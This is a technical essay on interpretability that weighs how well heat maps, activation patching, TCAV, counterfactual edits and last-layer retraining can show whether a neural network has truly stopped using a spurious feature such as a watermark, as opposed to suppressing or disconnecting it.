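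The law also does not show that a counterweight opposed anything in the intact network. In the backup network, take a marked picture and the same picture without the mark. A dose of λ sets u1 to (1 + λ)/2 on the marked picture, so u2 becomes (1 − λ)/2. Since u2 is always 0 on the unmarked picture, its contribution is

E(λ) = 0.5 − 0.5λ.

This is a perfect straight line with γ = −0.5, so u2 is a counterweight by definition, although it contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1. Whether a unit opposes the answer in the intact network depends on own + γ, which is 0 for u2 and can be positive for other counterweights. The backup heads in GPT-2 small add 0.57 to the right name's margin in the intact model, so they could be counterweights without opposing the right answer.

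### Correction in ordinary runs and repair after damage

If standing opposition is common, it should be visible without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (September 2026) looked for it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by measuring the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the layer before it had written, with an average similarity of about −0.2. In the language model OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear by 21%.

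Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down changed the next layer's correction almost in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest components of that output almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this.

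Two findings do not fit the explanation that later layers simply stop opposing the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues removed that output completely, some later layers began to write in its direction. If they had only stopped opposing it, the similarity should have risen to about 0, but it rose above 0. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this may be a separate kind of self-repair, in a state the model never normally enters. The correction was also absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

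Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several kinds of repair together in November 2026. They damaged the heads that retrieve the right name in the name task and split the result as

H = D − R − B − N.

H is the drop in the right name's margin, and D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. R is the gain from weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and blocks of units, and N is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression (R), 0.51 from the other heads and blocks (B), and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalization (N). With twenty or more heads ablated, B was at least twice as large as R.

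They also froze the responding parts at their normal values in six sizes of Pythia. The table shows three of those sizes. A negative drop means the margin rose.

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Drop in margin | Drop with backups frozen | Drop with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

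In the smallest model, most of the repair disappeared only when they also froze the suppressors. In the larger two, freezing the backups mattered more. Larger models generally repaired less, partly because they had less suppression to release. Suppression lowered the right name's margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. When both groups were frozen, the drop in the larger two models exceeded the contribution lost, because freezing a head also affects the parts after it.

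These results are evidence against the view that all self-repair comes from the release of suppression, at least if suppression means lowering the right answer's score in the intact model. They don't refute Ahmad and colleagues' law, because B includes any part that responds, whether the response is proportional or all-or-nothing.

Other parts of the network also compensate when damage only weakens the heads. Gupta and colleagues deliberately stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia 410M at low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Training that weakens a watermark's carrier could similarly have less effect on the output than on the carrier.

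### Telling a backup from an opposing part

Rushing and Nanda's example of a unit that subtracts 0.7x can be written as a network with u1 = S, u2 = −0.7u1 and y = u1 + u2. On a marked picture, S = 1, so the output is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The table compares this network with the backup network.

| Intervention on a marked picture | Backup network | Opposing network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark from the picture | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 |
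| Ablate u1 and let u2 respond | 1 → 1 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Ablate u1 and freeze u2 | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → −0.7 |
| Ablate only u2 | 1 → 1 | 0.3 → 1 |

Freezing u2 lowers the output further in both networks, so freezing experiments like those of Gong and colleagues can show which parts compensate, but not how. Ablating u2 alone is more informative because it changes nothing if u2 is dormant but raises the output if u2 was opposing u1. Researchers could also distinguish a gradual response from a switch by measuring u2's contribution at many doses on individual inputs, which would avoid the averaging problem.

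The first two rows of the table show whether the later part has its own access to the feature. In the backup network, u2 reads the mark directly from the picture, so removing the mark has a much larger effect than ablating u1. In the opposing network, u2 gets information about the mark only through u1, so removing the mark and ablating u1 have the same effect. A part of a real network can combine the two arrangements. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later units also received information about the right answer by other routes.

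In the backup network, the total effect of u1 understates how much the network relies on it, and the network does not use u2 on any ordinary picture. In the opposing network, the total effect of 0.3 measures how much the mark changes the output, while the direct effect of 1 overstates it. This network uses u2 on every marked picture, because u2 limits the mark's influence.

Removing the mark's influence therefore requires disabling both units in the backup network. In the opposing network, disabling u1 is enough, but disabling only u2 would increase the mark's effect on the output from 0.3 to 1.

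## When two features occupy the same place

A researcher can alter the two units of the backup network one at a time. Two features of a picture are harder to separate if they are co-located, meaning that they share the same pixels, as a watermark and a carton do when the mark runs across the cardboard. Co-located features are a particular problem for heat maps, because a heat map attributes the network's output to certain pixels without showing which property of those pixels influenced it.

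Suppose the mark and the object fill one patch of a picture, and the network's score for "carton" is

aS + bC,

where S is 1 if the mark is present and C is 1 if the object is. Before retraining, (a, b) is (2, 1), and afterwards it is (0, 3). A picture with both features scores 3 each time. If nothing outside the patch affects the score, any method whose credits add up to the score gives the patch a credit of 3 before and after. Yet removing the mark lowers the score by 2 before retraining and by 0 afterwards. A team that looked only at heat maps would conclude that the retraining had failed, although it had worked completely.

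The opposite mistake is also possible. If retraining changed the weights from (2, 1) to (2, 0), the mark would matter as much as before and the object would no longer count at all. But the patch's credit would fall from 3 to 2, which looks like progress.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, give an example from trained networks. One classifier scored portraits for pointy noses and another for big noses. Three heat-map methods highlighted the nose for both, producing maps too similar to tell the classifiers apart. But the classifiers respond to noses in nearly opposite ways. When Cohen and colleagues edited portraits to lower the "pointy nose" score, the "big nose" score tended to rise.

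### Crossing the mark with the object

The remedy is to vary the two features independently. A crossed design uses four versions of a picture: one with both features, one with only the mark, one with only the object, and one with neither. If y(S, C) is the score, the effect of the mark is

- y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) when the object is present, and
- y(1, 0) − y(0, 0) when the object is absent.

If these two numbers differ, the mark and the object interact. A heat map whose baseline is the picture with an empty patch gives the patch a total credit of y(1, 1) − y(0, 0). This total involves only two of the four versions, so it cannot be used to calculate either effect of the mark. The table shows four networks for which the total is 3.

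| Score | Neither | Mark only | Object only | Both | Change when the mark is removed from a marked object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S + C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 × max(S, C) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3SC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Removing the mark from a marked carton distinguishes a network that computes 2S + C from one that computes 3C. It does not distinguish 3C from 3 × max(S, C), where either feature is enough, but a picture with only the mark does. In the last network, the mark counts only when the object is also present, so a team that pasted marks onto pictures of other things would miss the mark's effect.

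The design works best with scores, because accuracy changes only when an effect is large enough to change the answer. This may partly explain why the heat maps for the garbage-truck watermark changed in the experiment by Anders and colleagues, while accuracy hardly did.

Photographs of unmarked cartons make the design easier to carry out, since pasting a mark in is simpler than painting one out, but the researcher needs to know what to paste. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about watermarked X-rays. It says that people who know the artefact in advance can compare pictures with and without it, and that they turn to heat maps because they usually cannot anticipate every artefact. Someone who asks whether a network has stopped using a particular watermark already knows the artefact, so that reason for using heat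 maps does not apply.

### Training a network to look in the right place

If a wrong heat map means that a network relies on the wrong feature, correcting the map should correct the network. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to confirm this but found evidence against it. They compared several ways of training a network to ignore everything outside a mask that outlined the relevant area of each picture.

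One method, GradMask, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = classification error + λ ‖(1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x‖.

Here m is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 for pixels outside it, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the scores for the two classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if small changes to pixels outside the mask would change the gap between the scores. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalizes a similar gradient based on log probabilities.

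Viviano and colleagues introduced ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalizes the distance between the activations for the shuffled picture and those for the original. A similar adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the classifier to produce activations that the second network can't tell apart. As a control, Viviano and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled pictures with no penalty.

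They reversed the link between the spurious feature and the class in the test pictures to see which feature each network had learned. They measured performance by AUC, comparing pictures of the target class with pictures of the other class. In the patch example, a fully reversed test would contain only cartons without marks and marks without cartons. The weights (2, 1) give the cartons a score of 1 and the marks a score of 2, so every comparison ranks the wrong picture higher and the AUC is 0. The weights (0, 3) give an AUC of 1.

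The first task, an artificial one, was to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. During training, a small box in the bottom left or bottom right corner indicated the answer. An ordinary network learned to use the box and had an AUC of 0 on the reversed pictures. Networks trained with ActDiff or the adversarial method learned to count crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and performance stayed below the best possible level.

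All four methods moved the heat maps away from the box, and networks with better maps generally performed better. The control was an exception. Its training pictures contained no intact box, and it handled the reversed pictures, but its heat maps still highlighted the box.

The relationship was weaker in X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, and 90% of the ill patients in training came from one of them. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 when illness was unrelated to the collection, and 0.70 when the test reversed the correlation seen in training. In the reversed test, GradMask raised the AUC to 0.74 and ActDiff raised it to 0.73, and both also improved the heat maps. The control did best, at 0.77, but its heat maps did not consistently improve. These gains are small compared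 with the variation between training runs.

The last task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the ill patients were X-rayed from the same direction. The table shows the results on reversed test pictures. Overlap is the area that the heat map and the expert's mask share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Training method | AUC | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, input gradient |
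|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pictures (control) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Someone who judged the retraining by integrated gradients maps would have rejected the most successful network. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap of the maps with the mask fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Viviano and colleagues always highlighted as many pixels as the mask contained, so the share of highlighted pixels inside the mask fell from about 10% to about 4%.

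GradMask had the best overlap for the input gradient, though it only reached chance. It may still have had an effect, since an AUC of 0.20 shows strong reliance on the view and 0.49 does not. But an AUC near 0.5 is ambiguous. In the patch example, a network with weights (1, 1) gives a carton and a mark the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, but a network that ignores both also has an AUC of 0.5.

The mismatch likely arises because the two features occupy the same place. A different view changes the whole X-ray. In the averages that Viviano and colleagues computed, ill and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. The network could therefore recognize the view from pixels inside the mask, where Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might not remove the influence of spurious features. In the patch example, the weights (2, 1) and (0, 3) both have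 a GradMask penalty of 0, because neither network responds to anything outside the patch.

They also caution that heat maps and performance may agree better in other settings, because their experiments were all in medicine and used small samples and large shifts between training and test data. When pneumonia was unrelated to the view, no method beat ordinary training, and the ActDiff penalty lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

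### Heat maps of networks whose reliance is known

Heat maps can mislead even when the features lie in different places. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. Some networks were trained with captions that always named the right class, and others with less reliable captions. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the image. For cabs, all the networks relied more on the image than on the caption.

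Kim and colleagues then showed heat maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who rated how important the image and the caption were. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Here the caption had its own pixels, so the difficulty was judging from a map how much each area mattered.

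Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied false alarms in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, the images in one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They added the signal to clean images and counted how often the network's answer switched to that class. They classed a network as reliant if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

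They then compared heat maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Reliant networks scored 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the task and method, and normal networks scored 0.41 to 0.81. With the plain gradient method on the dog breed task, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the reliant network's (0.76 against 0.71). Some weak reliance may have remained in the normal networks, but it cannot explain why their maps looked so much like the reliant networks' maps. A team could therefore successfully retrain a network to stop relying on the tag and still get heat maps that highlight it.

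Zhou and colleagues tested whether attribution methods miss features that a network uses. They randomly assigned labels to pictures of two bird species, so the birds themselves couldn't be used to predict the label. Then they added an artefact, such as a watermark or a change of hue, to one class. A network that classifies over 95% of new pictures correctly must be using the artefact, so nearly all the credit should go to the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it gave that region only 69% of the credit, even though the region covered 40% of the picture.

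The random labels solve a problem with simpler tests. If the bird and the artefact both predict the label perfectly, a network may use either, so nobody knows what the right heat map should show. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on different backgrounds, where a network could do well using only the animal or only the background. They recommend that, before examining the real network, researchers train one that has to use a known feature and check that the heat maps reveal it.

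The methods in their tests also detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to training pictures of sheep but not to pictures of cows, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A heat map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep but could not highlight the missing square, because no pixel belonged to it.

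Bacha and George traced the mistake to the training data instead. They identified the training pictures that most influenced the answer, then calculated which pixels in those pictures mattered most to that influence, which highlighted the red square. This method shows what the network learned from its original training data. When the feature is already known, adding the square to the misclassified sheep would be a simpler test.

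### Training against an attribution method

Heat maps are even weaker evidence if the training method was designed to change them. GradMask penalizes input gradients, and in the pneumonia task it raised the overlap measured by those gradients from 0.10 to 0.17. But the overlap measured by covering parts of the image and recording the change in output stayed at 0.08.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied this problem in text. They trained a language model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using data that marked the words that justified each answer. The training objective was

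loss = classification error + λ × mismatch,

where the mismatch is the difference between the marked words and the words to which some attribution method gives credit. They then checked whether other attribution methods also gave the marked words more credit. The table shows how well each method ranked marked words above the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Top-layer attention uses only the attention weights in the last layer, while attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. DecompX follows each word's contribution through the whole model.

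| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| Mismatch measured by top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Mismatch measured by attention rollout, kept very low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 |

Training against top-layer attention changed little besides that attention. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model moved its use of other words to lower layers, where this method could not detect it. The model also did slightly better on reviews from other sources. A team could easily have attributed that improvement to better use of the marked words.

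Training against attention rollout, by contrast, had almost no effect on any of the methods with the usual objective. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the mismatch to stay very low, all the methods changed, but the model's score on new sentences from the same source fell from 94.4 to 91.1. This suggests that the model did come to rely more on the marked words and performed worse as a result.

They inferred reliance from other attribution methods, which have their own weaknesses, and studied one model and one task. Deleting or replacing words would have tested reliance more directly. Still, the results suggest that if a team trains a network against one kind of heat map, it should not use the same kind to show that the training worked.

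### Looking for the feature instead of the place

Defenders of attribution can reply that credit should go to features rather than pixels. Kim and colleagues proposed a way to do this called TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. For stripes, it works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets, and take its direction v.
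3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move along v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

They repeat this with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if the result does not differ consistently from 0.5. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a network for use. Among those who knew about the possible spurious signals, only the group with TCAV results rejected the network that relied on one. Their median rating was 2 out of 5, compared with 3 for the group shown a heat-map method and 4 for the group given no explanation. But TCAV did not reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers tested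 for it.

Suppose a hidden layer has one unit for the mark and one for the object, and the score is again aS + bC. Along the mark's direction, (1, 0), the score rises at a rate of 2 before retraining and 0 afterwards, so TCAV can detect the change that the heat map misses. However, if most marked pictures also show cartons, the probe may learn the mixed direction (1, 1)/√2. The rate is then 3/√2, or about 2.1, before and after retraining, so TCAV misses the change too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) therefore advises taking the examples with and without the concept from the same class.

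A TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If retraining changed the weights from (2, 1) to (0.1, 2.9), the mark would have almost no influence, but the TCAV score would stay at 1 because the network's score would still rise along the mark's direction for every picture. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the effect instead.

Another approach is to look at credit in hidden layers, where different units may respond to features that share the same pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method that computes heat maps for many pictures and sorts them into clusters, each possibly reflecting a different strategy. Delzer and Bender explain that the method can also use credit from deeper layers, which helps with overlapping features such as background texture and a colour cast. In one of their examples, half of the handwritten zeros are red and all other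 digits are white. Colour and shape lie in the same pixels, but the credit forms two clusters, one for zeros the network recognizes by colour and one for zeros it recognizes by shape.

This depends on the units separating the features. Suppose they mix them, with u1 = S + C and u2 = S − C. The score is then 1.5u1 + 0.5u2 before retraining and 1.5u1 − 1.5u2 afterwards. A marked carton has u1 = 2 and u2 = 0, so u1 gets a credit of 3 and u2 gets 0 both before and after retraining. An unmarked carton has u1 = 1 and u2 = −1, and its credits change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 1.5 and 1.5. The clusters can therefore reveal the difference only if the data include enough pictures in which one feature appears without the other. In their April 2026 comparison of correction methods, Delzer and Bender found that clustering struggled with complex features and with data in which such pictures were very rare.

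### Edited pictures

Counterfactual images avoid attribution altogether. Cohen and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers z and then reconstructs it. They change the list in the direction that lowers the classifier's score f most quickly,

z′ = z − λ ∂f/∂z,

and increase λ until the score has dropped by 0.6 or begins to rise again. The reconstructed picture then shows what the classifier responds to. If z had one number for the mark and one for the object, the weights (2, 1) would lead to an edit that changes the mark twice as much as the object. The weights (0, 3) would change only the object.

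To measure this without inspecting every picture, they run a second classifier, which recognizes the suspected feature, on the edited pictures. They divide the change in its score by the change in the first classifier's score, and call the result the relative change. As a check, they built a biased smile detector by adding 0.3 times an eyebrow detector's score to the original smile detector's score. For one portrait, the eyebrow detector's relative change rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

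They then used the method to test retrained networks. One data set shows waterbirds and landbirds, usually against a background that matches the type of bird. In an ordinary network, the relative change of a classifier for water was 0.35 and the AUC was 0.69. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group of pictures with the most errors, lowered the relative change to 0.25 and raised the AUC to 0.92. With another method, JTT, the relative change was 0.42 and the AUC was 0.65.

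The GroupDRO result is evidence that the network relies less on the background, but it doesn't show that the network stopped using it. The remaining 0.25 isn't proof of continued use either, because the water classifier may itself respond to birds that usually appear on water. Cohen and colleagues also report that their autoencoder had difficulty altering these pictures, and when an editor can't change a feature, the network will appear to ignore that feature even if it uses it.

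Edited pictures can also supply the missing cases in a crossed design. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a program edits a training picture until the network changes its answer, and an expert or a trusted network checks whether the object itself has changed. If only the spurious feature has changed, the edited picture keeps its old label and joins the training data. This can produce unmarked cartons even if every carton in the original data carries the mark. Delzer and Bender found this method the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared.

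### Several features at one position in a language model

Features can also share a position in text. A language model has a separate residual stream at each position. At the word "aunts", the stream may encode that the noun is plural, refers to women and describes relatives. A heat map over words can mark "aunts" as important to the output, but it cannot show whether the plural feature is the reason.

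Activation patching has the same limitation if it replaces the whole activation at a position, because this replaces every feature stored there. Suppose a model continues "The uncle next door" with "is", and a researcher replaces the activation at "uncle" with the activation at "aunts" from "The aunts next door". If the model now predicts "are", the cause could be the change in number, the change in gender, or both.

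English has the four words needed for a crossed design. Let S be 1 for a plural noun and C be 1 for a noun that refers to a female, and let the score for "are" be aS + bC. A model that uses only number would have b = 0, but the same two sets of weights as before show how the design separates the features.

| Activation copied | Features changed | Change in score, weights (2, 1) | Change in score, weights (0, 3) |
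|---|---|---|---|
| From "aunts" into "uncle" | Number and gender | +3 | +3 |
| From "uncles" into "uncle" | Number | +2 | 0 |
| From "aunt" into "uncle" | Gender | +1 | +3 |

The words also differ in spelling and frequency, so a careful test would repeat the comparison with other sets, such as "brother", "brothers", "sister" and "sisters". Patching only one direction within the activation could separate the features without matched words, but the patch might work through a dormant route.

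The result of patching also depends on the layer. In an early layer, most of the information about "aunts" is probably still at that word. By a later layer, attention heads may have copied its number to "door", where the model makes its prediction. Patching "aunts" in that later layer could then leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses number. Patching the whole activation at "door" in the last layer would change the answer whichever feature had produced it, because that activation already contains the prediction.

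## Whether a feature that can be restored has stopped being used

Testing a network on pictures that vary the mark and the object independently can show that the mark no longer affects the network's score, but not how easily the mark could affect it again. Retraining may have destroyed the network's ability to detect the mark, or it may have left that ability intact and only stopped it from affecting the output.

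There are two views on whether the second kind of network has stopped using the mark. The output view is that a network has stopped using a feature once the feature no longer affects its outputs. The capacity view also requires that the network has lost the capacity to use the feature, and that nobody can easily restore that capacity.

The best argument for the output view is that "use" describes what a network does with its inputs, and a part that never changes an output does nothing with them. The disconnected network does not use the mark, even though changing a single weight could connect u1 to the output. The capacity view also risks setting a standard that no network can meet, because training on enough marked pictures could teach almost any image classifier to rely on a watermark, including one that has never seen a watermark.

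The strongest argument for the capacity view is practical. Networks usually change after they are tested. Companies train them on new data, attach new last layers for other tasks, and publish weights that anyone can train further. If the carrier is intact, any of these changes could bring the watermark back. People who report that a network has stopped using a watermark usually want that to hold for later versions too.

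### Three end states

Consider a network with

u1 = kS and y = min(1, C + w · max(0, u1 + b)).

The constant b shifts the point at which u1 begins to affect the output. Engineers call such a constant a bias, but "offset" avoids confusion with biased data. Before retraining, k = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, so either the mark or the shape is enough for "carton". Changing any one of these numbers can make y equal C on every picture:

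- **Erased (k = 0):** u1 no longer tracks the mark.
- **Encoded but disconnected (w = 0):** u1 tracks the mark, but its value does not reach the output.
- **Suppressed but restorable (b = −2):** the route to the output is still there, but u1 + b never rises above 0.

The table shows how the three networks respond to tests on a marked picture of something other than a carton.

| Test | Erased | Disconnected | Suppressed |
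|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark from the picture | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Read the mark from u1 with a probe | chance | perfect | perfect |
| Multiply u1 by 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Set b to its old value of 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Fit new values of w and b to biased pictures | mark cannot return | mark can return | mark can return |

All three networks have stopped using the mark on the output view, but only the first has on the capacity view. Multiplying u1 resembles Lu and Ji's test, which amplifies what remains of a shortcut. Each change here can be undone with one number, but in a real network k stands for all the weights that detect the mark in the pixels, and the network would have to relearn those in training.

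How easily a feature can be restored also depends on the method. Suppose the network fails to recognize the shape of a marked carton, so C is 0 and the answer is wrong. In the disconnected network, a slightly higher w would raise the output, so ordinary training increases w. In the suppressed network, small changes to k, w or b have no effect because u1 + b stays below 0. Training therefore leaves them unchanged, although someone who knew the old offset could restore the mark immediately.

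### A new last layer on the same body

The last layer of an image classifier computes weighted sums of the activations from the rest of the network, often called the body. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed how much a network's robustness depends on this layer. They trained networks on data with a spurious feature, then kept the body fixed and replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set of examples in which the feature no longer indicated the class.

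Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and spurious feature the network handles worst. It rose from 74.9% to 92.9% for waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the spurious feature. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Worst-group accuracy on that task rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

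This worked because the bodies had learned the right features along with the spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. If a classifier's score is aS + bC, where S is the spurious feature and C is the right one, a new last layer can change (a, b) from (2, 1) to (0, 3) without altering the units that track S and C. S then no longer affects the output, but putting back the old layer would restore its influence at once.

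In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether training the whole network for robustness achieves more than refitting the last layer. On the bird pictures, GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group, reached 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of each network was refitted to balanced data, GroupDRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so GroupDRO's advantage had come mainly from its last layer. These scores measure how well the earlier layers encode the birds, so they don't show whether GroupDRO changed how those layers encode the background.

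Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied why spurious features persist in the body of a network. They trained small networks on lists of +1s and −1s. One function of the list, f_c, always gave the right label. A simpler function of other entries, f_s, matched the label with probability λ. Separate groups of units learned the two functions. When λ was high, f_s stayed decodable even after the network fully learned f_c, but it faded when λ was around 0.6. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by lowering the weights on the units that tracked f_s.

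Their formula for the training loss helps explain this. If the network's score is γ_c f_c + γ_s f_s, the average loss is

L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s), where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For λ = 0.9, the value of γ_s that minimizes the loss is about 2.2 when γ_c is 0. When γ_c is 5, f_c alone gives the right answer with over 99% confidence, but the best γ_s is still about 1.1. For λ = 0.6, the two values are only 0.4 and 0.2. Ordinary training thus puts little pressure on the network to remove a strongly correlated feature that it no longer needs.

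### Teaching the shortcut to a new layer

In *BiasFlow* (October 2026), Deng, Lin and Yang ran the opposite experiment on CelebA. They froze the bodies of several trained networks and fitted new last layers to the original biased data, in which blond men are rare. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except in the fourth column, which shows how often a linear probe on the body identified gender. The last column shows results after the whole network received 30 more passes of ordinary training on the biased data.

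| Training | Own last layer | New last layer, biased data | Gender probe | After 30 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% | 40.9% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% | 42.6% |
| GroupDRO with added penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% | 44.4% |

With a new last layer, the GroupDRO network did hardly better than the ordinary one. This doesn't show that the original network relied on gender, because the new layer learned the shortcut during the experiment, from data in which blond hair nearly always went with women. The original layer had reached 86.3% with the same body. Deng and colleagues say explicitly that neither the 40.7% nor the probe shows that the original layer used gender.

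The result does show that the body offers little protection to anyone who reuses it with biased data. But gender may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Only about 15% of the photographs in CelebA show blond people, so a layer fitted to the dataset without correcting for this imbalance may tend to predict "not blond" in doubtful cases. This would lower accuracy for blond men even if gender played no part. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that changes in optimization and in the strength of the available signals can also affect the score.

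The added penalty shows that the outcome depends on the body as well as the data. It trains the body to reduce the squared distance between the average activations for men and for women with the same hair colour. A new layer on the resulting body reached 64.1% instead of 40.7%, but the probe still identified gender 72.2% of the time. Activations can reveal gender even when the averages are equal. For example, if a unit is 0 for every woman and equally often −1 or 1 for men, both averages are 0, but its value reveals gender.

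Most of this protection disappeared when training could change every layer. After 30 more passes through the biased data, the network with the penalty scored 44.4%, and the one without it 42.6%. The penalty therefore makes the shortcut harder to restore for someone who can train only the last layer, but makes little difference to someone who can train the whole network.

Deng and colleagues also tested the penalty on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, with an artificial watermark pasted onto half of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy in the watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6%, nearly as high as the 76.0% on clean pictures. This is a good result on the output view, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the network has erased, disconnected or suppressed the watermark.

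### A feature hidden by its offset

In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (September 2026), Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri built a small network in which they could follow a suppressed feature exactly. The network compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs all 16. Each input number is a feature, and 0 means the feature is absent. Since 16 features must share four dimensions, they overlap. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, push the hidden activations in opposite directions along the same line.

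In simplified form, the position along that line is h = B − A, and the output for B is max(0, h + b). With b = 0, an input with B = 0.6 and no A gives an output of 0.6, while an input with A = 0.6 and no B gives 0. Lowering the offset b to −1 makes both outputs 0, although h is still 0.6 for the first input and −0.6 for the second.

Samanta and colleagues produced this state by keeping the compressing half of the network fixed and training the other half to give low outputs for B while still reconstructing the other features. Across 100 networks, the AUC for telling whether B was present fell to 0.505, about chance level. Restoring only B's old offset raised it to 0.815. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In a comparable set of 30 networks, the AUC was 0.853 before the suppression and 0.820 after the restoration.

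The restoration was incomplete partly because A and B share a line. An input with A = 0.3 and B = 0 gives the same h = −0.3 as one with A = 0.6 and B = 0.3, so no output layer could distinguish them. Deleting the line removed B but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, whereas suppressing B at the output left A unaffected.

A higher output is not enough to show that the feature has returned, so a restoration test has to include inputs without the feature. Samanta and colleagues also replaced max(0, h + b) with the absolute value |h + b|, which brought B's output back up but made the output respond more strongly to A, the wrong feature. With an offset of −1, B = 0.6 alone gives 0.4, and A = 0.6 alone gives 1.6. The AUC fell to 0.159, well below chance.

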